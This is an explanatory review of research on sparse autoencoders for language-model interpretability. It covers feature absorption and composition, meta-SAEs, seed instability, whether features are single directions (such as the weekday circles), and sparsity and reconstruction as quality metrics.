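Leask and colleagues illustrate the problem with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. Suppose the model represents "blue" and "square" as perpendicular unit vectors b and q, so the activation for a blue square is b + q. An SAE can describe this activation with separate latents for "blue" and "square" or with one latent for "blue square".

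| Dictionary | Latents in total | Active on a blue square | L1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Separate | 3 + 3 = 6 | b and q | 1 + 1 = 2 |
| Combined | 3 × 3 = 9 | (b + q)/√2 | √2 ≈ 1.41 |

As with "short", the combined latent gives an exact reconstruction with a smaller penalty. Absorption works only when one concept implies the other, but blue things can have any shape. The SAE still reduces the penalty here because it has other latents for blue circles and blue triangles.

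Learning combinations takes more latents than learning each concept separately. With ten colours and ten shapes, an SAE would need 100 combined latents instead of 20 separate ones, which a large dictionary might have room for but a small one does not. So enlarging the dictionary, the usual remedy for missing concepts, also makes it easier to learn combinations.

Early in 2024, Demian Till argued that the L1 penalty could make SAEs learn combinations of features instead of the individual features (*Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?*). In March, Anders, Neo and colleagues tested this on a tiny network with two pairs of features (*Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*). Every example contained one feature from each pair, like a colour and a shape. The SAEs mostly learned the combinations, and changing the learning rate or the penalty didn't reliably help.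 Even when 75% of the examples contained only one feature, the SAEs recovered the individual features only some of the time.

Commenters found a flaw in the first version of the experiment. The two features in each example always had equal strength, so the SAE's training data gave no basis for treating the original four directions as more real than the four combinations. Anders agreed. In the second version, the strengths varied independently, and the SAEs learned the combinations even more cleanly.

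The penalty also explains this. If the strengths are a and b, the penalty is a + b with the original directions and √2 times the larger strength with the combined directions. For strengths spread evenly between 0 and 1, these average 1.00 and 0.94.

This difference is small, and it arises in a case with exactly as many combinations as features. Anders and colleagues expected SAEs to recover the original features when there are many of them and each combination is rare. One commenter recalled an earlier, larger experiment in which SAEs had done so under some settings. The toy models therefore show that the penalty can favour combinations, but we can't use them to estimate how often this happens in a language model.

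*Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that an SAE whose L0 (the number of active latents) is too low mixes correlated features to improve its reconstruction, and that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0. An L0 that is too high also causes mixing.

### Taking the Einstein latent apart

An SAE's decoder directions are vectors, so researchers can train a second SAE on them. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask did this in *Showing SAE Latents Are Not Atomic Using Meta-SAEs* (August 2024). Their first SAE, for the residual stream before layer 8 of GPT-2 small, had 49,152 latents. They trained the second, which they called a meta-SAE, only on the first SAE's decoder directions. It had 2,304 meta-latents and used about four of them to reconstruct each direction.

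The original SAE had a latent that fired on references to Albert Einstein, and the meta-SAE rebuilt that latent's direction from six parts. The right-hand column gives the Einstein latent's cosine similarity to comparable latents in an ordinary SAE with 3,072 latents, when a comparable latent was among the six closest.

| Meta-latent | Strength | Similar latent in the small SAE |
| --- | --- | --- |
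| Science and scientists | 0.31 | 0.39 |
| Prominent figures | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| Cosmic and astronomical terms | 0.25 | 0.30 |
| German names, places and words | 0.21 | 0.31 |
| Electricity and energy | 0.20 | none |
| Words starting with a capital E | 0.19 | none |

Bussmann, Pearce and Leask think we should have expected latents to break into smaller parts. When a model processes a mention of Einstein, it probably also represents science, fame and Germany. These concepts always accompany Einstein, so the sparsest solution is a single latent that adds all of them.

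They admitted to being slightly selective with their examples, and some latents break down less neatly. The latent for the Android operating system breaks into mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities. The rugby latent's parts include Ireland and words starting with R. The most common meta-latent fires on 2% of all latents and has no clear meaning.

To check the decompositions more systematically, Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini the descriptions of a latent's meta-latents and asked it to pick that latent out of five. It chose correctly for 73% of 1,000 latents, compared with 20% expected from guessing. But the four wrong options were random latents, so descriptions that only roughly matched the right one would often have been enough.

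The meta-SAE explained 55% of the variance of the decoder directions. By a rough estimate, if those directions were random in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, using four of the 2,304 parts for each one could explain only about a tenth of the variance. But 45% of the variance was still unexplained, and the post says that "Einstein is greater than the sum of his meta-latents". If the six Einstein parts were perpendicular and the Einstein direction had length 1, the parts would account for about 37% of it (the sum of their squared strengths).

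Some causal evidence also comes from GPT-2 small, where switching off the Tokyo latent and turning on the Paris latent made the model more likely to predict France, French, Europe and the euro in sentences about Tokyo. With meta-latents, the researchers could change the language and currency while leaving Tokyo in Japan and Asia.

I would not put much weight on this experiment, which involved a handful of major cities. For Tokyo, the researchers managed only four of the fifteen possible combinations of changes. One of the edits that moved Tokyo to France worked by adding a meta-latent for words containing "-us", which they found unsatisfying as an explanation.

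A commenter objected that someone could probably train a smaller, lossy meta-SAE even on an ideal SAE, and that the post needed to state mathematically what atomic latents would look like. The team replied that the latents of an ideal SAE would have no structure relating them, so a meta-SAE would find nothing. The GPT-2 latents clearly fail that standard.

The meta-latents aren't necessarily the fundamental units, and the team never said they were. They noted that a meta-SAE as large as the original SAE would learn the same latents again. When they replaced the meta-latents' directions with the closest latents from ordinary small SAEs and retrained the encoder, the reconstruction got only slightly worse. So the meta-SAE mostly expresses a large SAE's latents as combinations of latents like those a small SAE learns.

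### Moving latents from a large SAE to a small one

Using small dictionaries might give researchers simpler latents, but small dictionaries are incomplete. In July 2024, *Stitching SAEs of different sizes*, by Bussmann and Leask, showed this by moving latents between SAEs trained on the same layer of GPT-2 small.

An SAE's output is a sum, so adding latent j from a larger SAE to a smaller one changes the reconstruction from x̂ to x̂ + fⱼ(x)dⱼ. If the latent carries information that the small SAE lacks, the reconstruction error falls. If the small SAE already covers the concept, the concept is added twice, so a feature of strength 3 that the small SAE had reconstructed correctly would come out as 6.

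They added each of the 1,536 latents of one SAE, one at a time, to an SAE with 768 latents. They also measured how similar each latent's decoder direction was to the closest one in the smaller SAE.

| Highest cosine similarity | Error fell | Error rose |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 or lower | 628 | 29 |
| Above 0.7 | 281 | 598 |

The 657 latents in the top row were called novel. One of them fires on "make sure". The closest latent in the smaller SAE has a similarity of only 0.35 and fires on words like "suggest" and "note". Adding all 657 to the smaller SAE at once reduced the squared error by almost 10%.

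The latents in the bottom row, called reconstruction latents, mostly rework information that the small SAE already has. Inserting them required removing the similar latents from the small SAE. Most of these swaps slightly increased the error, but nearly all lowered L0. Some reconstruction latents closely resembled several latents in the small SAE, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square".

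The division between similar and dissimilar latents is rough. About a third of the similar latents reduced the error when added, so they must have carried something new. Bussmann and Leask described the 0.7 similarity threshold as somewhat arbitrary, and Leask and colleagues had to lower it to 0.4 for two Gemma Scope SAEs. Still, nearly all of the dissimilar latents reduced the error, which is hard to explain if the small SAE already captured everything.

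This proves that particular small SAEs are incomplete, but it can't prove that every SAE is. The largest one in the study had 98,304 latents, far fewer than Anthropic's. The results suggest a tradeoff between completeness and atomicity, because a larger dictionary gains new concepts but also combines old ones. As one commenter put it, an SAE of any size has some features "split too finely" and misses others that are too rare.

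The same commenter thought the most useful SAEs might combine latents from SAEs of several sizes. Bussmann and Leask had tried this by collecting the novel latents from a series of SAEs and retraining the decoder. Their "Frankenstein" SAE with 40,214 latents had a lower error than the ordinary one with 98,304. But it left out the latents that make a large SAE sparse, so it needed many more active latents per token (a higher L0). A Frankenstein SAE with about 10,500 latents had an L0 of 110, against 44 for an ordinary SAE with 12,288. Bussmann and Leask weren't sure whether the higher L0 mattered, since low L0 is only a proxy for readability.

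### Different seeds, different latents

A number called the seed determines the random weights from which SAE training starts. If SAEs found a unique set of units, changing the seed would only change the order of the units.

At first this looked roughly true. Braun and colleagues (2024) reported in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* that their training runs were robust across two seeds. Leask and colleagues found that 94% of the latents in one GPT-2 SAE had a counterpart in another of the same size, with a similarity above 0.7.

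In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported much less agreement in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. They trained pairs of SAEs on the same data in the same order, changing only the seed. An algorithm then matched the latents in each pair of SAEs one-to-one to maximize their average similarity. They counted a latent as shared if matching by encoder directions and by decoder directions gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

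Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained with different seeds on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their latents. SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. When nine seeds were used on the Pythia layer, about 35% of the latents in an SAE had no match in any of the other eight, and this share seemed to be levelling off above zero as seeds were added.

Many latents in one SAE were interpretable but had no close match in another SAE trained with the same settings. For example, one SAE had a latent for the abbreviated country name in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its similarity to its assigned partner in the other SAE was 0.10. So a single training run misses concepts that another run would find.

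These results conflict with the earlier ones largely because the earlier SAEs were smaller and used ReLU with an L1 penalty. Paulo and Belrose found that, even at the same sparsity, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty agreed more across seeds than TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of latents active. Overlap between seeds fell with larger dictionaries and rose with longer training. Paulo and Belrose also learned from Google DeepMind that every SAE in Gemma Scope started from the same seed, so agreement between those SAEs is poor evidence of uniqueness.

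The largest study so far suggests that the unmatched latents are mostly the less important ones. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK SAEs with 16,384 latents each on layer 7 of GPT-2. For each latent in one SAE, they calculated the share of the other 95 SAEs that had a latent with a decoder similarity to it of at least 0.7. This share averaged about 75%. They called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. They then compared several SAE designs, including JumpReLU, which learns a separate firing threshold for each latent.

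| SAE design | L0 | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ReLU with L1 | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Of the designs compared, the most reproducible was also the least accurate. Training the TopK SAEs for longer helped at first, but about 8% of the latents were still unstable after 10 billion tokens.

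Unstable latents fired on 0.18% of tokens on average, compared with 0.44% for stable ones, and more of them responded to fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation. Removing unstable latents worsened the reconstruction and the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when four times as many were removed.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found that, although the unstable latents differed between SAEs, they lay in nearly the same region of the activation space. This region had fewer effective dimensions than the one spanned by the stable latents. Similarly, two people can describe positions on the same map with different axes, one using north and east and the other using north-east and south-east.

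A synthetic test supported this explanation. Gerasimov and colleagues placed 80 features in general positions in a 32-dimensional space and another 20 in a single plane. SAEs recovered the 80 almost perfectly with every seed. They covered the plane too, but a latent from it reappeared in an SAE trained with a different seed only about a quarter of the time. The test shows that crowded planes are enough to produce unstable latents, though the researchers don't claim that all unstable latents in real models arise this way.

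They ran another control, this time on an untrained GPT-2 with random weights. The stable latents largely disappeared, so the stable latents in the trained model depend on something it learned.

Even the modest agreement in these studies requires enough training. *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that when compute is limited, reconstruction can look finished while the decoder directions from different seeds match barely better than random ones, within 1.5% of that baseline. Someone tracking only reconstruction error would therefore stop training too early.

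### Latents that work as a group

Sometimes a single latent is too small a unit of analysis. In *Compositionality and Ambiguity*, Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom (2024) looked for latents that fire on the same token more often than expected by chance. If latents i and j were independent and fired on fractions pᵢ and pⱼ of tokens, they would fire together on a fraction pᵢpⱼ. In SAEs for GPT-2 small and Gemma 2 2B, many pairs fired together less often than this, but some fired together much more often, and these formed clusters.

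One cluster of latents in Gemma 2 2B fires on the word "of" in phrases about quantity. One latent is active in every case, and others respond to "one of", "some of" and "all of". The "some of" latent fires more strongly than the "all of" latent on "many of", and less strongly on "almost all of". A person can interpret each latent separately, but has to compare strengths across the group to know which quantity the text describes.

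The clusters became smaller and rarer as dictionaries grew. An SAE for the same layer with a lower L0 (22 instead of about 80) had a similar cluster with more distinct categories, which suggests less blending. This fits the blue-square argument that a large, sparse SAE tends to give a combination its own latent, while a small or less sparse one can represent it by firing several latents at once.

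### Choosing a size for the task

Even if no dictionary size gives the true units, researchers can pick the size that works best for a particular job, as Leask and colleagues recommend. Bussmann, Pearce and Leask compared this to choosing a level of description in the natural sciences, where cells and organisms are both useful. For a question about physicists, "Einstein" may be a better unit than "German" plus "science".

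Leask and colleagues' tests show why the choice of dictionary size has to depend on the task. They trained a simple classifier on the single best latent from each SAE, using eight datasets with tasks such as judging the sentiment of Amazon reviews. The effect of dictionary size on accuracy varied by dataset. On a test of removing one concept without disturbing others, larger SAEs generally did worse, though not at every step. Leask and colleagues offer no rule for choosing a size in advance, so in practice someone has to train or download several SAEs and compare them.

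I think this is a good answer for people who want a tool, since they can measure whether it works. It's much weaker for enumerative safety, which has no score for picking the right size, and where another size or seed would give a different list of features. Paulo and Belrose similarly concluded that an SAE's latents are a "pragmatically useful decomposition" rather than an exhaustive list of what the model uses.

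Researchers can at least reduce the dependence on the seed. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents of several SAEs, removed near-duplicates, and started a new SAE from those that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained about as much variance as an ordinary SAE and had far fewer unstable latents. But the pooled SAEs all had the same number of latents, so the result doesn't show which size to use.

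## Doubts that models are built from single-direction features

Each latent writes along a single direction, so choosing a dictionary size only makes sense if latents of that kind can capture a model's concepts. In August 2024, Lewis Smith, who worked on SAEs at Google DeepMind, asked how much of a model consists of such directions in *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*. His essay introduced the distinction between weak and strong forms of the linear representation hypothesis.

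Smith thought there was good evidence for the weak claim that some or many features are directions, but considered the strong claim, that all or nearly all are, much more speculative. Finding many directions in a model is weak evidence that it contains nothing else.

He thought that SAE researchers usually also assumed that a person can understand each direction's meaning in isolation. That assumption could be false even if the strong claim is true. For example, a network might use a direction to count how many times it has repeated some internal step, and nobody would work out the direction's meaning by reading the texts on which it fires. If the strong claim and this assumption both hold, a large enough catalogue of features describes the whole model, which is what enumerative safety requires.

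### Days of the week in a circle

The strong claim that every feature is a single direction already had a counterexample. In May, *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reported that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. This puts Sunday next to Monday, whereas a line would put them at opposite ends. Each day is about 51 degrees further round than the one before, so "two days later" is a turn of about 103 degrees.

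A circle lies in a plane, so two ordinary directions can always describe it. Engels and colleagues therefore needed a test for when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of one-dimensional ones. They called a feature reducible if some rotation splits it into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together, as dog breeds might be. A circle meets neither condition. A point's horizontal position leaves only two possible values for its vertical position, so the two are not independent, and both are non-zero at almost every point, so they are active together.

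Engels and colleagues used SAEs to search for such features. As with the blue square, the sparsity penalty favours firing one latent over two, so an SAE tends to learn many latents that point to different places around the circle instead of a few along its axes. Neighbouring latents then have similar decoder directions. So they grouped latents by the similarity of their directions, rebuilt the activations from one group at a time, and examined the resulting shapes.

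Engels and colleagues found circles for the days, the months and the years of the twentieth century in Bloom's SAEs for GPT-2 small, each in the right order. Out of 1,000 groups of latents, these ranked 9th, 28th and 15th respectively on a combined measure of irreducibility. They also found circles for days and months in SAEs that they trained on Mistral 7B. The SAEs had split each circle into several latents, which look like separate concepts until someone groups them. Engels and colleagues found few other interpretable examples and didn't know whether few existed or their method had missed them.

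They then looked for tasks in which a model might use the circles, and chose prompts such as "Two days from Monday is" and "Four months from January is".

| Model | Days, correct out of 49 | Months, correct out of 144 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |

To test whether the two larger models relied on the circle, Engels and colleagues fitted a map from the activation on the day's token to a point on a circle. They moved the activation to the point for a different day and replaced everything outside the circle's plane with its average over all prompts, so nothing else in that activation could indicate the day. In early layers, this shifted the answer almost as much as copying in the entire activation from a prompt about the other day. The effect fell around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the final token.

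The plane they had found with SAE latents also worked. They scored each intervention by how much Mistral still preferred the original answer to the new one, so a negative score means success. At layer 8, the SAE's plane scored −2.01 and a plane fitted directly to that layer scored −2.58. When they applied both planes to layer 6, the SAE's scored −2.32 and the fitted one scored 0.03, so the SAE's plane was arguably more robust.

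This is good evidence that later layers read the day from the circle, but weaker evidence about how they do the arithmetic, because the result would be the same if they read off the day and then calculated the answer in some other way. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites a later finding that a model can arrange a cyclic concept in a circle without using the circle for the computation.

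### One circle or seven directions

In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for July 2024, published shortly before Smith's essay, Chris Olah responded to the circles. He conceded that the definition in *Toy Models of Superposition* had conflated the claim that features are one-dimensional with the claim that they are linear in the mathematical sense. He thought the second claim was much deeper. It means that a model represents several features together by adding their vectors, and a more intense feature by scaling up its vector.

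A circle of days of the week can satisfy both requirements if its plane is nearly perpendicular to other features, and if distance from the centre represents intensity while the angle represents the day. Each point on the circle then defines a ray from the centre that behaves like an ordinary one-dimensional feature. Probes and steering vectors still work, because a researcher looking for "Tuesday" only needs Tuesday's ray. Engels and colleagues largely accepted the distinction, and clarified that their circles are "linear" in the sense that they lie in a subspace of low dimension, though more than one.

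Olah thought that most interpretability research could adapt to multidimensional features with little change, but that a failure of addition or scaling would send it "back to the drawing board". One candidate for such a failure, listed in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026), is a recurrent network that encodes a token's position in concentric layers, so distance from the centre seems to represent the position. That network isn't a transformer, though, and the evidence from transformers mostly concerns shapes such as circles and spirals.

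Olah's definition preserves linearity but makes it harder to list a model's features, because a continuous circle has infinitely many rays and none is privileged. The number of latents an SAE learns for the circle would depend on the SAE's dictionary size.

He suggested distinguishing one continuous feature from a collection of separate ones by checking whether the model puts "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday. Engels and colleagues had some evidence of this from Mistral, where "very late on Monday" lay slightly towards Tuesday and "very early on Monday" slightly towards Sunday.

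Gupta and colleagues tested this much more thoroughly in October 2026, mainly on Llama 3.1 8B. Clock times shifted the days around the circle in the expected direction, but by at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", shifted them by similar amounts.

They also used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and pushed the activation halfway to the next day. This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. An equally large push in a direction outside the circle's plane changed it by one to two hours, so the model does represent the time of day, but outside that plane. When they moved an early activation steadily around the circle, the model's output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. They concluded that the model has seven discrete states arranged in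 a circle, but noted that weekdays are discrete to begin with, so a continuous concept such as colour might behave differently.

Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) found in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* that ordered circles like that of the months can emerge when a network compresses features that are each one-dimensional. The statistical tests from 2024 can't rule this out. A straight line passes through at most two corners of a heptagon, so seven separate states in a ring will look about as irreducible as a true circle.

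The best-known counterexample to the strong claim is therefore weaker in 2026 than it was in 2024. It still doesn't fit well with the usual picture of superposition, in which feature directions are nearly perpendicular. Neighbouring days of the week on an evenly spaced circle have a cosine similarity of about 0.62, measured from the centre. A list of seven latents also leaves out the order of the days.

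### What a list of features leaves out

Smith's own arguments were mostly philosophical and drew on Daniel Dennett and Ludwig Wittgenstein. One is a regress argument. Suppose someone explains how a model recognises Arabic by pointing to its Arabic feature. They still have to explain how the model determines when to activate that feature. If it uses another feature, the same question applies to that one. At some point, a mechanism has to recognise Arabic without relying on a feature that already represents it.

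A catalogue of features doesn't seem to be enough to explain a model. A latent that only checks for letters of the Arabic alphabet and one that is sensitive to Arabic grammar could get the same description, although they work very differently. This doesn't by itself refute the strong claim that models are built from single-direction features. A defender can reply that features are the model's variables and that the weights connecting them do the computing, which is a large part of why people study circuits.

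Smith's next argument concerns what Dennett called tacit representation, where a system acts on knowledge that no part of it explicitly represents. The chess program AlphaZero might choose a move because a search through many positions favoured it. The program has a variable for the chosen move but may have none for the reason. Similarly, a bacterium behaves as though it were trying to reproduce but contains no representation of that goal.

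If language models have tacit goals, a complete list of a model's features could have no entry for a goal the model pursues. Smith had no example of this in a language model, and he said he would be fairly surprised to find a literal tree search in one's weights. So tacit goals are a possibility that enumerative safety has to rule out, but the argument doesn't establish how likely they are. They are also hard to test for, because a search for a "goal" latent would fail both if the goal were tacit and if the SAE had missed it.

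*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) raises a related worry about treating an activation as a "bag of features", because most computer programs use more complex structures. "The dog bit the man" and "the man bit the dog" would give the same bag, so a model also needs some way to record who did what. A researcher could call "dog as the biter" a separate feature, but then the number of features grows with every combination.

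Smith also advised researchers to infer what a representation means from its function in the model. In small Pythia models, he had seen latents that, within a particular circuit, tracked whether a noun was singular or plural. He would have given many of them a narrower meaning if he had gone by the texts on which they fired most strongly.

Two other results support this advice. GPT-2 represents weekdays in a clear circle but got only 8 of the 49 weekday sums right, about one more than guessing would, so the circle doesn't show that the model can calculate with it. Lee and colleagues describe a network trained on moves in the board game Othello. Linear probes were only 62% to 75% accurate at telling whether a piece was black or white, but 99% accurate at telling whether it belonged to the player about to move. Someone who had tested only for black and white would probably have concluded that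 the network didn't represent the board linearly.

The drawback, as with specialised SAEs, is that researchers have to choose what to study in advance.

### What evidence could settle it

A commenter on Smith's essay pointed out that existing techniques may be unable to distinguish "the strong claim is false" from "the strong claim is true, but people can't understand the features". Another asked what experiment could tell the two apart, even in principle. The first commenter thought researchers would need a definition of "feature" that didn't depend on human interpretation.

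Smith was more optimistic. He thought that finding a structure that had a clear function in the model but wasn't a single direction would be strong evidence against the single-direction picture, and he cited the circles. He admitted that a defender could always avoid the objection by making the definition vaguer. He also thought that stronger versions of the hypothesis predict a set of true features on which good enough SAEs should converge, and as far as he knew, nobody had found this even in toy models. The meta-SAE results, published later that month, were consistent with his doubts.

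In 2026, Lee and colleagues argued that the weak claim that some features are single directions can't be refuted, because its defender can always reply that a counterexample wasn't one of the "some" features. They proposed that each claim name one model, one location in it, one feature and one dataset, and specify whether the model only forms the representation or also uses it. By this standard, the weekday circle involves several separate claims, and the evidence that Mistral reads the day from it is much stronger than the evidence that it represents time continuously there.

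Few papers still defend the strong claim that models are built from single-direction features. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* calls it "almost certainly false" for transformers. However, the version it rejects also requires directions to be universal and disentangled, so it is easier to reject.

### Smith's review and the turn to weights

Smith later wrote that his essay had been too cautious and that its title should have said the hypothesis *is* wrong. He now thought the regress ruled out any version in which every feature also has a single human meaning. He found it more defensible to say that directions are a model's main internal format, without taking a position on what they mean, but he was still sceptical. He thought SAEs remained useful for exploration and debugging, as an approximation rather than a search for the model's true variables, but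 he wasn't sure they were worth the effort of developing them.

His verdict on the regress is probably too strong if it covers people who think the explanation comes from circuits, but it is a fair criticism of the hope that we can understand a model by cataloguing its features.

Some researchers have meanwhile tried decomposing a model's weights, the numbers fixed by training that determine what it computes, instead of its activations. They look for simple components that add up to the original weights:

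W = W₁ + W₂ + … + Wₙ

On any given input, only a few components should be needed to reproduce the model's output. Each component is meant to be a mechanism, so this approach starts from what the model's parts do.

Suppose that one layer moves every day on the weekday circle forward by one step. An SAE might need seven latents to describe the days before the layer and seven more to describe them after it. Decomposing the weights could describe the change as a single component that rotates the plane, whether the circle was continuous or had only seven states.

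In early 2025, a group that included Lee Sharkey, a co-author of Cunningham and colleagues' 2023 paper on SAEs, proposed a method that divides a network's weights into components, and tested it on toy networks whose workings they already knew. If the components add up to the original weights, they leave out no part of the network, unlike an SAE's reconstruction. But the method could still divide the weights incorrectly, and a person would still have to work out what each component does.

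## Sparsity and reconstruction as measures of quality

Unlike the toy networks that Sharkey's group used, a language model has no known set of true features to check an SAE against. In 2024, researchers instead mostly compared SAEs by plotting reconstruction against sparsity.

### The curve and the designs that moved it

The plot shows each SAE as a point, with L0 on one axis and reconstruction, measured as variance explained or loss recovered, on the other. Researchers train several SAEs that differ only in sparsity and join the points into a curve. The L0s and squared errors given earlier for Anthropic's four-layer model form such a curve. A design that reconstructs better at every L0 is called a Pareto improvement.

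Gated, TopK and JumpReLU SAEs all improved the curve, largely by reducing shrinkage. Suppose that on some token the encoder's raw values for three latents are 3, 2 and 0.3, and the 0.3 is only interference from other features. In an ordinary ReLU SAE, each latent needs a negative bias, say −0.5, to stay silent on weak values like 0.3. But the bias also lowers the other two latents to 2.5 and 1.5. The newer designs can output 3, 2 and 0:

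- A Gated SAE calculates separately whether a latent fires and how strongly, and applies the L1 penalty only to the first calculation.
- A TopK SAE keeps the k largest values, sets the rest to zero and has no L1 penalty.
- A JumpReLU SAE gives each latent a learned threshold θ, and passes on any value above θ unchanged.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested Gated SAEs on Pythia-2.8B, Gemma 7B and a one-layer model. A Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute per training step, so they gave the ordinary SAEs 50% larger dictionaries. The Gated SAEs still had a better trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction everywhere they tested, and typically needed half as many active latents for a comparable reconstruction.

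In June 2024, Anthropic researchers replicated this result and found that TopK SAEs did about as well as Gated ones. *SAEBench* later found that JumpReLU fell between the two at L0s below 100, and that most of the newer designs performed about equally well at L0s between 100 and 500.

### Whether the latents improved too

Halving L0 halves the length of each token's description, which is a gain if the latents stay equally interpretable. To test whether they do, Rajamanoharan and colleagues had people rate 342 latents as interpretable, maybe interpretable or not interpretable, without knowing which design each came from. On a scale from 0 to 2, the Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. They concluded that the two kinds were similarly interpretable. Anthropic's team scored 100 latents blind and found no discernible difference between standard, Gated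 and TopK SAEs.

As a side effect, the new designs produced more latents that fired often. A standard SAE with an L0 of 38 had 13 latents that fired on more than 1% of tokens, while a TopK SAE with an L0 of 50 had 261. At an L0 of 100, dozens of latents fired on more than 10% of tokens, and most of those seemed uninterpretable. The team responded by using lower L0s, where the frequent latents looked fine.

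The tanh penalty, which Anthropic had abandoned, had given SAEs a better curve of reconstruction against sparsity, but their latents had seemed less readable. In the same update, however, the team partly withdrew this judgment. TopK and Gated SAEs also had many latents that fired often, yet were no less readable, so the team thought the tanh SAEs might not have been as bad as they had seemed.

The best defence of plotting L0 against reconstruction is that researchers had few alternatives. Neither metric needs labelled data, and optimising them had already produced readable latents. Anthropic acknowledged that the "metrics we optimize are only proxies for interpretability" and said that people would ultimately have to judge SAEs by whether they help with debugging models, steering them or finding circuits. It was reasonable to start with a proxy that was easy to compute, but a year of architecture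 work then relied mainly on it.

### Tests with known answers

One alternative was to pick a task that researchers already understood. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2025; first circulated in 2024) used a sentence-completion task in GPT-2 small. The model reads "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Earlier work had found that the model's circuit for this task uses three facts: which name occurs once, which is repeated, and which comes first.

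They used labels to build a dictionary for these facts. The direction for "the single name is Mary" is the average activation over prompts where this is true, minus the average over all prompts. An activation is then approximately the overall average plus three directions, one per fact. To change Mary to Alice, they subtract Mary's direction and add Alice's. This dictionary worked well on their tests, so SAEs could be compared against it.

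They tested SAEs by replacing activations with reconstructions to see whether the model could still do the task, and by deleting the reconstructions to see whether it no longer could. They also edited one fact by changing two latents, and checked whether the model's prediction matched the one it would have made if that fact had really been different.

An SAE with one latent for every combination of the two names and their order, about 100,000 in total, could represent every prompt with a single active latent. It would look very good on the plot, but changing one name would mean replacing the whole activation. To catch this in the editing test, Makelov and colleagues also measured how much of the reconstruction each edit removed.

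Ordinary SAEs trained only on prompts from the task reconstructed the activations well enough, but were markedly worse than the supervised dictionary at editing. SAEs trained on general text, the kind most people use, did worse at both reconstruction and editing. Gated SAEs and especially TopK SAEs trained on the task were competitive with the supervised dictionary. Here, SAEs with a better sparsity-reconstruction curve were better for editing too. But Makelov and colleagues had also improved how they chose SAEs for editing, and training on a single narrow task is about the most favourable case for an SAE.

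Adam Karvonen and colleagues applied a similar idea in 2024 to models trained on games of chess and Othello. Researchers know the exact state of the board after each move, so they can check whether a latent matches a fact such as "there is a knight on F3". Karvonen's team also compared latents with simple strategic configurations.

The weakness of such tests, as Makelov and colleagues pointed out, is that the model may not use a concept that is meaningful to people. For example, an SAE trained on the Othello network from the debate about linear features could lose points for having latents for "mine" and "yours" instead of "black" and "white".

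### When the correct dictionary loses

In a toy model, researchers choose the true features, so they can check directly whether sparsity and reconstruction measure an SAE's quality. In *Sparse but Wrong*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso used a toy model with 50 orthogonal features in 100 dimensions, with 11 active on average. They built the ideal SAE by hand, with one latent for each true feature, and limited it to an L0 of 5. Its squared error was 4.88. An SAE trained at the same L0 had a lower error, 2.73, even though its latents were mixtures of several features.

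The plot would therefore rank the wrong SAE above the correct one. At L0s of 1 and 2, the trained SAEs explained more than twice as much variance as the correct SAE, though their latents bore little resemblance to the true features.

Mixing lowers the average error here, just as adding some of s to the latent for g did in hedging. Unlike in hedging, this SAE has a latent for s, but the sparsity constraint keeps it from switching on.

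Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also started an SAE at the correct solution in a model with two active features on average. With the SAE's L0 set to 1.8, training moved it away from that solution. The latents for the other features picked up a positive component of one feature if it tended to occur with them, and a negative component if it tended not to. Most pairs of topics rarely occur together, so a latent for French poetry could end up with a small negative component of a Harry Potter feature.

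An L0 that was too high also did damage, but many latents stayed correct. When it was too low, every latent suffered.

One test for this in language models measures how strongly typical activations line up with latents that shouldn't be active. If the latents are clean, the result should be near zero. For SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, it jumped when L0 fell below about 200, and SAEs near that point were also best at finding labelled concepts. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100. The measure is only a guide, because it doesn't always rise when L0 is too high.

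In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team discarded the encoders of trained SAEs, kept the dictionaries, and used a slower search to choose the latents for each activation. Dictionaries from SAEs with a high L0 were better, even when the search could use only a few latents.

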